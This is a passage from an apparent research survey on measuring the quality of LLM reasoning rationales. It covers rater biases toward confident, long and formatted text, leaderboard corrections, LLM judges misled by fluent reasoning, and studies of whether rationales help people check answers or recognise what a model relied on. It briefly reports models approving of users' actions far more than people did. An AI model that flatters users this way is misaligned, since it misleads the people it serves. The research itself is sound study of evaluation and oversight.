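The entropy measures how concentrated the entailment model's probabilities are, but not which label they favor. It is 0.57 whether the model assigns 0.90 to entailment or to contradiction, with 0.05 for each of the other two labels. A rationale whose steps contradict one another could therefore match the entropy of a reference whose steps support one another.

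To test the Alignment Score, Wang and colleagues generated several rationales for each question and found the most common answer. They then compared an ordinary rationale for that answer with the highest-scoring one. An LLM judge found the high-scoring rationale more coherent in 28.5% of pairs and less coherent in 12.0%, with the rest tied. It found the high-scoring rationale more readable in 45.5% of pairs and less readable in 22.5%. The high-scoring rationales also did better with each of three judges and three entailment models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the score tracks human preferences.

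But no people chose between these rationales. Even the "human-preferred" references came from GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wang and colleagues removed those with wrong answers, then kept only the ones an LLM judge scored highly for coherence and readability. The test therefore shows that an LLM judge tends to favor rationales that resemble ones an LLM judge scored highly. Wang and colleagues did inspect the references themselves, but in the appendix they describe this as a sanity check "rather than collecting human preference labels".

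## What leads raters to prefer reasoning that scores worse?

We can't tell from votes alone whether people who pick rationale B in the pens example missed its false price or noticed it and preferred B anyway. To find out, researchers have varied how texts are written and measured how people's judgements change.

### Confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports two experiments with crowdworkers. In the first, one group marked ten kinds of error in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A different group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. The paper calls these ratings preference scores, although nobody had to choose between two texts.

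The researchers then predicted the ratings from the error marks using Lasso regression, which gives unhelpful predictors a weight of zero. Six of the ten errors lowered the ratings. Refusing a reasonable request lowered them most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the request lowered them much less, so a text could contain a false statement and still get a good rating. The other four errors had zero weight, but each occurred in under 1% of texts, so raters may still mind them.

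Raters might not care about false statements, or they might not notice them. The second experiment bears on this question. The researchers gave the models a hidden instruction to write assertively, cautiously, in simple language or in complex language, then collected new ratings and error marks for 1,500 texts. They also checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table excludes texts in which the model refused to answer.

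| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Researchers reported errors at less than twice the crowdworkers' rate in the cautious texts, but at eleven times their rate in the assertive texts, even though the crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Confident wording made people report fewer errors, and there is no sign that it made the texts more accurate.

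The researchers' own figures are rough. They knew what they were testing, and they checked only about 60 texts per instruction, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. Besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the texts that did answer tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong.

Assertive texts also got better ratings. Across all the texts, overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. These correlations don't establish the direction of cause, since people may describe a good answer as assertive because it is good.

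First impressions seem to affect error marking too. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a text that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these texts, even though being irrelevant did not make them less true. Conversely, raters who had to look for errors before giving an overall score gave scores that followed the errors more closely. So raters' instructions can partly determine how much their votes reflect correctness.

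Later work has extended the finding to other kinds of pleasing text. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. Participants still preferred and trusted the approving assistants more. In another study it covers, training five models to sound warmer increased their factual errors. But the review also cites evidence that readers in many settings prefer text that sounds less human. None of this work repeats the test of assertive wording with newer models.

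### Length and detail

*DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) looked for the causes of people's choices in 5,000 comparisons that OpenAI had released. In each one, a rater saw a Reddit post and two summaries of it, and picked the better summary. The researchers used GPT-4 and simple counts to label every summary with factors such as "fluent", "short" or "two invented facts".

They then treated the factors as players in a league. When a rater preferred one summary, each of its factors scored a win over each of the other's, and any factor that both summaries had cancelled out. The Bradley-Terry-Luce model turns these wins into strengths p, so that

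P(factor i beats factor j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

This is the Bradley-Terry model from earlier with p in place of exp(r).

The strongest factor was serving the same purpose as the original post (0.074), followed by clarity (0.059). Having no invented facts came seventh (0.038), and being in the longest quarter by character count came eighth (0.034). The weakest factors were more than two invented facts (0.007) and more than two off-topic facts (0.010), with being in the shortest quarter also near the bottom (0.014). The formula gives "no invented facts" an 85% chance of beating "more than two invented facts", and "longest" a 71% chance of beating "shortest".

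A single invented fact ranked between the ten strongest factors and the ten weakest. Raters clearly penalized summaries full of invented facts, but just one made much less difference. Rationale B contains one false statement, which may not be enough to lose a vote if people judge rationales as they judge summaries.

The method can credit attributes that didn't affect the rater's choice. If a rater preferred a long summary with one invented fact to a short one with none only because of its length, the method would still count a win for "one invented fact" over "none". SHAP rankings have the same problem with correlated attributes. GPT-4's labels were also imperfect. In a manual check, it was right about 89% of invented facts and 83% of relevance judgements.

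How strongly people prefer longer text depends on the material. Hu and colleagues found a clear preference for longer summaries of news articles and a weaker preference for longer summaries of Reddit posts. In the crowdworker study, ratings rose with length until the text became repetitive.

### Length and formatting in public votes

The best current evidence comes from Compar:IA, a site run by the French government on which visitors compare two anonymous models. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote*, analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models. They added differences in presentation to the Bradley-Terry model:

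P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)))

Each Δ is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as the amount of bold text, measured in standard deviations. Each γ is a weight fitted to the votes, and a difference of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning by exp(γ). The ratings r account for whatever is constant about each model, including its average quality.

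| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The figures are changes in the odds of winning. They shrink from left to right because long answers also tend to have more lists, headers and bold text, so the estimate for any feature tested alone includes effects of the others. In the full model, greater length raises the odds by 8.3% and a more varied vocabulary by 16.8%.

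These effects are small. An 11% rise in the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%. Adding length and language to a model that already included formatting raised its accuracy on the votes from 63.5% to only 64.2%. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) similarly found that people's bias towards longer answers was consistent but modest, and that length alone could not separate chosen answers from rejected ones.

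Length matters much more when answers are short. Among answers below the median length, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds by 44.6%, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. This fits the finding that people dislike very brief summaries, and it would count against rationale A, which is a single sentence. The effect of bold text on mathematical questions is uncertain, because the estimate of +16.3% comes from only 1,472 votes and its 95% interval includes zero.

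Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. In the formatting-only version of the analysis, it raised the odds by 30.1% when people voted after one exchange and by 7.4% when they voted after several. People who have seen more of a model's work may rely less on its appearance. But visitors decide whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the dataset, warns that some visitors may not read both answers carefully and may vote on length, tone or formatting.

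### How leaderboards correct for style

These small preferences apply to every vote, so they can move a model far up or down a ranking. Leaderboards correct for them by fitting the formula above and ranking models by r alone. Chatbot Arena, then run by LMSYS, introduced this correction in 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter* (2024) reported a weight of 0.249 for length, about eight times the largest weight for any kind of formatting. It measured length as a relative difference, (lengthA − lengthB) / (lengthA + lengthB), so 20 extra words count for more in a short answer than in a long one. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

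Compar:IA now applies a similar correction by default. On the live site in July 2026, the correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. Scale AI's leaderboard corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting, according to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

It isn't clear that the corrected rankings are more accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues compared them with seven benchmarks that don't use votes. The raw ranking had a rank correlation of 0.717 with the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The correlation fell to 0.703 after correcting for formatting and to 0.635 after also correcting for length and language. Correcting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, although none of the differences was statistically significant.

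If better models also write longer and better-organised answers, the correction removes some of their real advantage. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. For rationales, then, a correction for length could penalise the written-out steps that raters are supposed to reward. Another approach is to measure correctness separately. Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, added a ranking by factual accuracy in July 2026 (Arena, *Product Changelog*, 2026).

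### Arguments for a wrong answer

A rationale's argument can win people over, as well as its style. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested how far rationales change people's minds about commonsense questions. They took 50 questions from each of two datasets, Social IQA (SIQA), which is about social situations, and CommonsenseQA (CQA), which is about general knowledge. For each question, they used the correct answer and one wrong answer.

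GPT-4o wrote one rationale for each answer and one against it. Five people then read one or both rationales and rated how plausible the answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers compared the average rating with ratings from an earlier study in which people saw no rationale.

| Dataset | Rationale shown | Rating rose | Rating fell | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA | For | 28% | 22% | 50% |
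| SIQA | Against | 2% | 69% | 29% |
| SIQA | Both | 11% | 44% | 45% |
| CQA | For | 30% | 27% | 43% |
| CQA | Against | 9% | 33% | 58% |
| CQA | Both | 13% | 44% | 43% |

Rationales for an answer seem much weaker than rationales against it, partly because the first and fourth rows combine two opposite effects. A supporting rationale raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.47 points on SIQA and 0.45 on CQA, but it lowered the rating of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44. The researchers suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious.

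Together, the two effects make it harder for people to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Without rationales, people rated correct SIQA answers 1.76 points higher than wrong ones. When every answer came with a rationale supporting it, the gap shrank to 1.03. On CQA it shrank from 1.94 to 1.05. The length of the rationale had almost no effect on how far ratings moved, so its content probably mattered more in this experiment.

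The comparison has weaknesses. The ratings with and without rationales came from different people, which could account for some of the change, and the overall shift for supporting rationales on SIQA was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Participants also rated answers rather than choosing between rationales. Unlike the question about the price of a pen, common-sense questions rarely have a certain answer, so a good argument can be a sensible reason to change one's mind.

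### Do LLM judges have the same weaknesses?

Palta and colleagues gave the same questions and rationales to 17 language models. Supporting rationales raised the models' ratings of wrong answers by 0.82 to 1.03 points, about twice as much as they raised people's. Unlike people, the models also rated correct answers higher, but the increase was smaller, so the gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers narrowed, as it did for people.

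*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tests judges more directly. Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and got only 23.2% right. LLM judges then decided whether each answer was correct, first seeing only the answer and then seeing the reasoning as well. The table converts the results into shares of the wrong answers and of the right ones.

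| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | Wrong answers accepted: with reasoning | Right answers rejected: answer only | Right answers rejected: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama3-8B | 77% | 92% | 10% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Seeing the reasoning led the small judges to accept nearly everything. Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of answers overall without the reasoning and 88.0% with it. The strongest judges used the reasoning to find mistakes, but it also led them to reject too many correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 44% of them after reading the reasoning.

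When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, every judge, including the strong ones, became more likely to accept wrong answers. Tu and colleagues suggest that its mistaken reasoning is more convincing. The judges all date from 2025 or earlier and had to give a verdict without thinking first, so newer judges may do better. But the models that write the reasoning have also improved, and this experiment suggests that better writing makes mistakes harder to catch.

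The researchers also tried to make the reasoning less fluent by inserting four true but irrelevant sentences at the start, such as one about the Earth's orbit. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%, although 44.8% of the answers in this test were right. The same sentences usually did less harm at the end of the reasoning. Because the inserted sentences were grammatical, the test was about relevance and coherence rather than fluency, but it still shows that judges can reject a correct answer because of how the reasoning reads.

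Assertiveness can affect models too. *AfriSyCo* (2026) found that assertive wording from a user shifted models' responses by 30.4 percentage points on average. Those models were answering questions, not judging other models' rationales, so the result only suggests that model judges might be affected in the same way.

### When agreement is a shared mistake

A judge can agree with raters because both prefer the same flawed rationales. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs, each with one sound rationale and one that is convincing but flawed, and choose the sound one in 60. Metric J usually identifies the sound rationale, and its few errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. Metric K mostly rewards confident, detailed writing.

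| | Picks the sound rationale | Agrees with the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Metric J | 90% | 58% |
| Metric K | 65% | 95% |

Metric K is right on all 60 pairs that the raters got right and on five more, and it is wrong where they are on the other 35. Anyone who validated the two metrics against votes would choose K over J.

In general, if a metric picks the sound rationale with probability a and a rater does so with probability h, then

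agreement = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h) + 2c

where c is the covariance of their successes: how much more often both are right than they would be if their mistakes were unrelated. For J, c is zero and agreement is 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58. For K, c is 0.60 − 0.39 = 0.21, which adds 0.42 to the agreement. The ceilings on pairwise accuracy calculated earlier assumed that c was zero. When it is positive, a metric can reach or pass those ceilings without being any better at judging reasoning.

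The experiments above give good reason to think c is often positive, but they don't measure it. Palta and colleagues gave people and models the same rationales, but we can't tell from the published averages whether the same rationales fooled both. *DSArena* suggests the opposite, since its judges chose the report they considered more correct far more often than users did.

Metrics that learn from votes run the greatest risk of repeating voters' mistakes. In July 2026, Arena began ranking models with reward models, which are trained on its users' choices to predict what people will prefer. Training adjusts a reward model to match votes, so it does not correct a mistake that most voters make.

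### Good reasons to like detail and confidence

Raters sometimes have good reason to prefer detail or confidence. A rationale with more steps is easier to check, and a reader who can't fill the gap in rationale A is right to want B's extra working. Confidence is also useful if the writer is right more often when they sound sure.

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used GPT-4o to infer the reasons behind 18,319 Chatbot Arena votes. The most common were clarity (48%), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%), with conciseness at 15%. Fifty people who looked at samples of the votes usually agreed with the inferred reasons, but they, like GPT-4o, were guessing why someone else had voted. An observer might also credit thoroughness when the voter simply preferred the longer answer.

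In the crowdworker study, texts written in complex language had fewer factual errors (18.6%) than those in simple language (25.0%), so trusting expert-sounding prose might have helped readers slightly, although the difference could be chance. But a hidden instruction set how assertive the model sounded, so its confident tone didn't indicate whether it knew the answer. Readers who trust confidence may be following a habit that works with people they know but not with a model told to sound sure.

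Collecting more votes on naturally occurring answers can't separate the two readings, because better answers may also be longer and more confident. Matching texts on length helps a little, but texts of equal length can still differ in other ways, such as confidence. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) matched human fact-checks (351 words on average) and model fact-checks (334 words) on length before asking 99 people which of two was more persuasive.

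A better design changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend. For example, an experimenter could show raters the same rationale with and without bold text and attribute any difference in votes to the bolding. Hosking and colleagues came close, but their models wrote a new text for each instruction, so the facts changed along with the tone.

Changing the tone and the truth separately would reveal even more. Suppose an experimenter writes four versions of B, with a correct or a false unit price and in confident or hedged wording, and asks different raters to compare each one with A. The results, invented here, might be:

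| Wording of B | Prefer B, correct price | Prefer B, false price | Votes lost to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| Hedged | 60% | 35% | 25 points |

In this case, confident wording hides the error, because raters penalize the false price only when the wording is hedged. If B lost 25 points for the false price in both rows, raters would simply like confident writing, and there would be no reason for a correctness metric to count their votes as mistaken.

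The same approach can test the effect of length. One version of A could include an extra sentence giving the price of each group of three, and another an equally long sentence repeating the answer. Raters who want detail should reward only the first, so those who reward both are responding to length.

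## Is the rationale people prefer the one that helps them most?

Rationale B in the pens example gives the wrong answer for a large order. At $0.67 each, 300 pens come to $201, but at three for $2 they cost $200, which is what Rationale A's method gives. Rounding hides this error only in smaller orders. A reader may have sensible reasons for preferring B, such as its visible working, and still learn the wrong price from it.

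To find out whether people prefer the rationales that help them most, researchers have to measure what people do with a rationale as well as how much they like it. Researchers have studied people using rationales to check an answer, to learn, and to work out how the model reached its conclusion.

### Finding a planted mistake

Lim and colleagues ran the most direct test of checking. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and factual research problems in six formats, and kept 27 problems that it solved correctly in all six. In plain chain of thought, the model works through the problem step by step. In Plan-and-Solve, it writes a plan and then carries it out. In Least-to-Most, it splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order. In Buffer of Thoughts, it adapts a stored template. In self-consistency, it generates several chains and the majority answer is used. In the sixth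 format, it answers directly.

Fifty students each saw all six formats on three problems. For one problem, some of the rationales contained a planted error, and the students had to name the faulty step or say there was none. Afterwards, they chose the format they found most helpful for evaluating AI outputs.

| Format | Votes | False alarms | Located, if a step was named | Located, all planted errors |
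|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve | 13 (26%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Chain of thought | 11 (22%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Least-to-Most | 11 (22%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 19 of 26 (73%) |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 7 (14%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| Direct answer | 3 (6%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 15 of 26 (58%) |
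| Self-consistency | 0 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 30 of 46 (65%) |

The other five participants saw no difference between the formats. A false alarm means a participant named a faulty step in a sound rationale or answered "I cannot determine". The fourth column gives the paper's location rates, which leave out trials in which the participant named no step. The last column gives the rates with those trials included.

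Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer planned and decomposed formats but check answers better with plain chain of thought. The evidence for the preference is weak. Thirteen people preferred Plan-and-Solve and 11 preferred chain of thought, and if 24 people picked between two formats at random, they would split at least that unevenly 84% of the time. Participants also rated chain of thought highest for ease of understanding (4.12 out of 5) and for how far they would rely on it (4.04).

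The difference in false alarms is also weak evidence. With 26 sound rationales in each format, a gap at least as large as two against five would occur by chance about 42% of the time. The difference in locating errors is more convincing, at 21 of 24 for chain of thought and 12 of 24 for Plan-and-Solve. But the researchers planted errors in only six rationales for each of these formats, so two or three errors that were unusually hard to locate could account for much of the gap. Least-to-Most, which was as popular as chain of thought, had the most false alarms but a high location rate, so the more popular formats weren't consistently better or worse for checking.

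The answers to narrower questions are more informative. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, 16 participants chose chain of thought, 9 chose Least-to-Most and 6 chose Plan-and-Solve. For identifying where the reasoning went wrong, the counts were 10, 13 and 5. So participants mostly named the two formats with which they had located errors best. They seem to have known roughly what helped them find mistakes, and to have considered other things when they picked an overall favourite. A developer who wants rationales that people can check would do better to ask which format makes errors easiest to find than which one people prefer overall.

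### Deciding whether to believe an answer

Checking is harder for people who can't solve the problem themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates questions from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Participants decided whether to accept each answer and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

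Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments on both sides. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered.

| Shown with the answer | Rated helpful | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | not asked | 60.4% | 54.2% |
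| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |

People rated the one-sided argument helpful most often, and they accepted more wrong answers with it than with anything else. The full trace had the lowest helpfulness rating, yet its readers judged 60.4% of answers correctly, compared with 58.3% for readers of the one-sided argument.

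Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their further conclusion that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The acceptance rate was 21 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones with either the full trace or the two-sided arguments, against 6 points with the answer alone, so the trace was just as informative. People shown the two-sided arguments were less willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, which makes those arguments the better choice if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. With about 100 wrong answers per group, the acceptance rates have margins of error of roughly 10 points either way.

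The individual ratings also give reason to doubt perceived helpfulness as a measure, because a "helpful" rating mostly indicated that the reader had come to believe the answer. People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful, compared with 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. Their judgements were right 55.8% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 66.7% when they didn't. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in acceptance is far too large for that.

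### Learning from a rationale

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, measured usefulness by whether a rationale changed people's answers. Five crowdworkers answered each question, read a model's rationale and answered again, and the researchers combined their answers by majority vote. A rationale counted as useful if the first answer was wrong and the second right, and as not useful if the second was wrong. If both answers were right, the researchers labelled it "unsure", because the reader may not have needed it.

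On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, 17.8% of rationales were classed as useful, 35.0% as not useful and 47.2% as unsure. On OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science, the figures were 15.3%, 54.9% and 29.9%. The rationales came from GPT-3 and two smaller models, all far weaker than current models.

These shares make the rationales look worse than they were. A rationale could count as useful only if people had first got the question wrong, so none of those in the "unsure" cases could qualify. Without those cases, at least 34% of the rationales on StrategyQA and at least 22% on OpenBookQA corrected a wrong answer. The paper also describes the "not useful" rationales as misleading, although this group includes cases in which people were wrong from the start and stayed wrong. However, the useful share may be too high, because no comparison group answered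 twice without seeing a rationale. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who changes a wrong answer gets the right one, so some of the "useful" rationales may only have prompted a second guess.

A rationale can be useful in this sense even if it is false. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The rationale gave his birth year as 1888 and dated the movement to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early. Readers correctly concluded that he could have. Any metric for step correctness should score this rationale poorly.

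Joshi and colleagues also had people judge StrategyQA rationales on eight properties:

- grammar
- factual accuracy
- support for the model's answer
- contrast between the possible answers
- new information
- whether the text gives the answer away
- freedom from irrelevant inventions
- conciseness

No property predicted usefulness well alone or in a pair. In combination, six were associated with usefulness, and the exceptions were support for the model's answer and freedom from irrelevant made-up content. The first exception makes sense, since a rationale that strongly supports a wrong answer will lead people to it. The researchers take the second to mean that readers can ignore irrelevant material. But the combined effect was small, with reported log odds of 0.139. If this is a regression coefficient, the odds of being useful rise by only about 15%, which would take a rationale from a 17.8%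 chance of being useful to about 20%.

Follow-up questions gave better evidence of learning. They rephrased the original question, reversed its answer, or required similar reasoning. For example, after reading a rationale about whether the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland, people were asked whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. Rationales that were useful on the original question usually raised accuracy on the follow-ups, while the "not useful" ones often lowered it.

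### GEN-U and weaker readers

Follow-up questions also gave Joshi and colleagues an automatic score, GEN-U, in which language models take the place of the human reader. One model answers each follow-up question without the rationale, and another answers it with the rationale:

| Answer without the rationale | Answer with the rationale | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0 |
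| Right or wrong | Wrong | −1 |

GEN-U is the most common score across the follow-up questions. Suppose the questions ask for the price of 15, 30 and 300 pens, and the model gets all three wrong unaided. With rationale A, it should get all three right and score 1, 1, 1. If it follows B and rounds to the nearest dollar, it gets $10, $20 and $201, which scores 1, 1, −1. The most common score is 1 for both rationales, so GEN-U doesn't reflect the error that B's false price causes on the third question. An average would give A 1 and B 0.33.

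GEN-U tracked human usefulness better than the correctness of the model's original answer did, but not closely. The researchers measured this with Theil's U, which is 0 if one variable gives no information about another and 1 if it determines it. GEN-U scored 0.227, and answer correctness scored 0.035. They then used GEN-U as a reward in training T5-Large, the smallest of their three models. Useful rationales rose from 15.1% to 17.0% and "not useful" ones fell from 44.1% to 40.2%, but the model's accuracy also fell, from 67.0% to 65.1%. The test set had roughly 457 questions, so the gain was only about nine useful rationales and could be due to chance.

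Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, developed a similar idea for long reasoning traces. They gave a small model the first 2% of a stronger model's trace, then 4% and so on, and recorded how often the small model solved the problem. The average success rate over these lengths is the trace's transfer utility. A trace scores well if it helps the small model early and throughout.

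Among 12 reasoning models, the most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked first for avoiding redundancy but 11th for transfer utility, which measures how useful a model's traces are to a weaker model. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first for transfer utility and 11th for avoiding redundancy. A metric that penalises redundancy would therefore have given higher scores to traces that helped weaker models less, probably because weaker models need some of the steps that a strong model can skip. Scores from open reward models didn't track transfer utility either. The rankings were similar whichever small model was given the traces, with a rank correlation of about 0.90 between the two main ones. But the study had no human participants, and the gaps in reasoning that cause problems for a small language model may differ from those that cause problems for a person.

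### Choosing a plan and then using it

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compares preference with usefulness on a much larger scale, but it studies plans. A plan gives the steps for solving a problem but leaves the work to the reader, so it is not quite a rationale, although people judge both by reading steps. The study used four language models to write two plans for each of 300 maths and trivia questions. People said which plan they expected to help more, then received one of the two at random and tried to answer the question by following it, using a calculator or web search. The 126 participants made 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts at following a plan.

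The researchers considered a plan more helpful if people using it answered more accurately and quickly, after adjusting for each person's skill. The table gives the share of questions on which each predictor picked the more helpful plan. Ties count as half right, so guessing scores 50%.

| Predictor | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| People's majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
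| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

The reward models matched people's preferences on 53% to 67% of questions. They were generally better at predicting which rationale people would choose than which one would help them.

Some of the shortfall is noise, because each plan had only about seven runs. Where two plans were nearly equal, the label for the better one may be wrong, so even a perfect predictor would score below 100%. A comparison based on random assignment doesn't depend on these labels. People did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen, so their choices didn't simply reflect what suited them personally.

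One maths question asked how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game, given her total points over 15 games and her other baskets per game. Most people preferred a plan that used totals and divided at the end to one that used per-game figures from the start. Both plans were valid, but only 30% of those who used the preferred plan got the answer right first time, while everyone who used the other succeeded. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by people and an AI agent, and found that most involved a correct step carried out badly. A metric for step correctness would miss this because it measures whether the instruction is right, not how easily someone can follow it.

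Surface features of the text also predicted people's preferences better than they predicted helpfulness. In both maths and trivia, people favoured plans with fewer steps, and in trivia they also favoured plans that repeated words from the question. Five such features explained about 12% to 14% of the variation in preference, but only about 5% of the variation in helpfulness for trivia and almost none for maths.

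### Traces that teach models

Developers also use reasoning text to train other models, and text that trains a model well may be hard for a person to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models on 3,798 questions about events that overlap in time. For each question, they prepared four kinds of text: DeepSeek R1's reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an explanation that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, and a short, always correct trace from a program that extracts the relevant facts.

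R1's traces produced the most accurate model in three of four cases, the exception being Qwen3-8B. The program's correct traces did worse than the summaries and explanations. The researchers then showed each kind of text to a separate group of 25 people, who read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5.

| Text | Could follow each step | No major gaps | Consistent with the facts | Mental demand | Frustration |
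|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 trace | 3.46 | 3.33 | 3.34 | 4.65 | 4.58 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.24 | 2.87 | 2.04 |
| Explanation | 4.28 | 4.26 | 4.29 | 2.92 | 2.42 |
| Program's correct trace | 4.84 | 4.72 | 4.84 | 2.31 | 2.42 |

The paper labels these figures medians, but values such as 3.46 can only be averages. People rated the R1 traces worst in every column. Across all the interpretability questions, R1 averaged 3.40, still above the midpoint of the scale, so readers found the traces demanding rather than incomprehensible.

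The result is a reason not to choose training data by readability, but it doesn't establish that unreadable text is better for training. The R1 traces were also longer, since the summaries were limited to 100 words, and contained exploration that the other texts left out. Either difference could explain why the traces trained models well. Each person saw only one kind of text, so people rated rationales rather than choosing between them.

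### Recognising what the model used

A faithful rationale reflects what produced the answer, and readers may believe they can judge this from the text. In the exam study, readers said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of responses, compared with 56.5% for R1's own trace. But DeepSeek V3 wrote the argument after R1 had answered. The argument could not have helped produce that answer, so it was less likely than the trace to be faithful.

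Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this ability directly. They took reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 school-level maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. The settings removed all randomness, so any change came from the deletion. If the regenerated sentence differed in meaning from the original, the deleted sentence had influenced the original.

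Eighty people, all with university degrees, then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which had influenced the target. Participants saw how the target would begin without the influential sentence. They identified that sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant got 48%. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right 40% of the time. Accuracy was 37.8% on R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's.

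An example from the paper suggests why the task is so hard. In the problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence states that each sprint is 60 metres. The right choice is the earlier sentence about breaking the problem down step by step, because deleting it makes the model start its next sentence differently. The natural choice is the earlier sentence that gives the sprint length, but deleting it changes nothing because the model can still read the length in the problem.

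The participants may therefore have understood the argument. They were looking for the fact that the target sentence relied on, while the test measured what had prompted the model to write it. The test also deletes only one sentence at a time, so it misses a sentence's influence when another sentence can take its place. The result is still evidence against reading a trace as a record of what caused the model to write each sentence, as someone monitoring a model might want to.

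Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used a different measure, based on the final answer. They stopped a model's solution before and after each step, had the model finish it 50 times from each point, and counted how often it reached the answer it had originally given:

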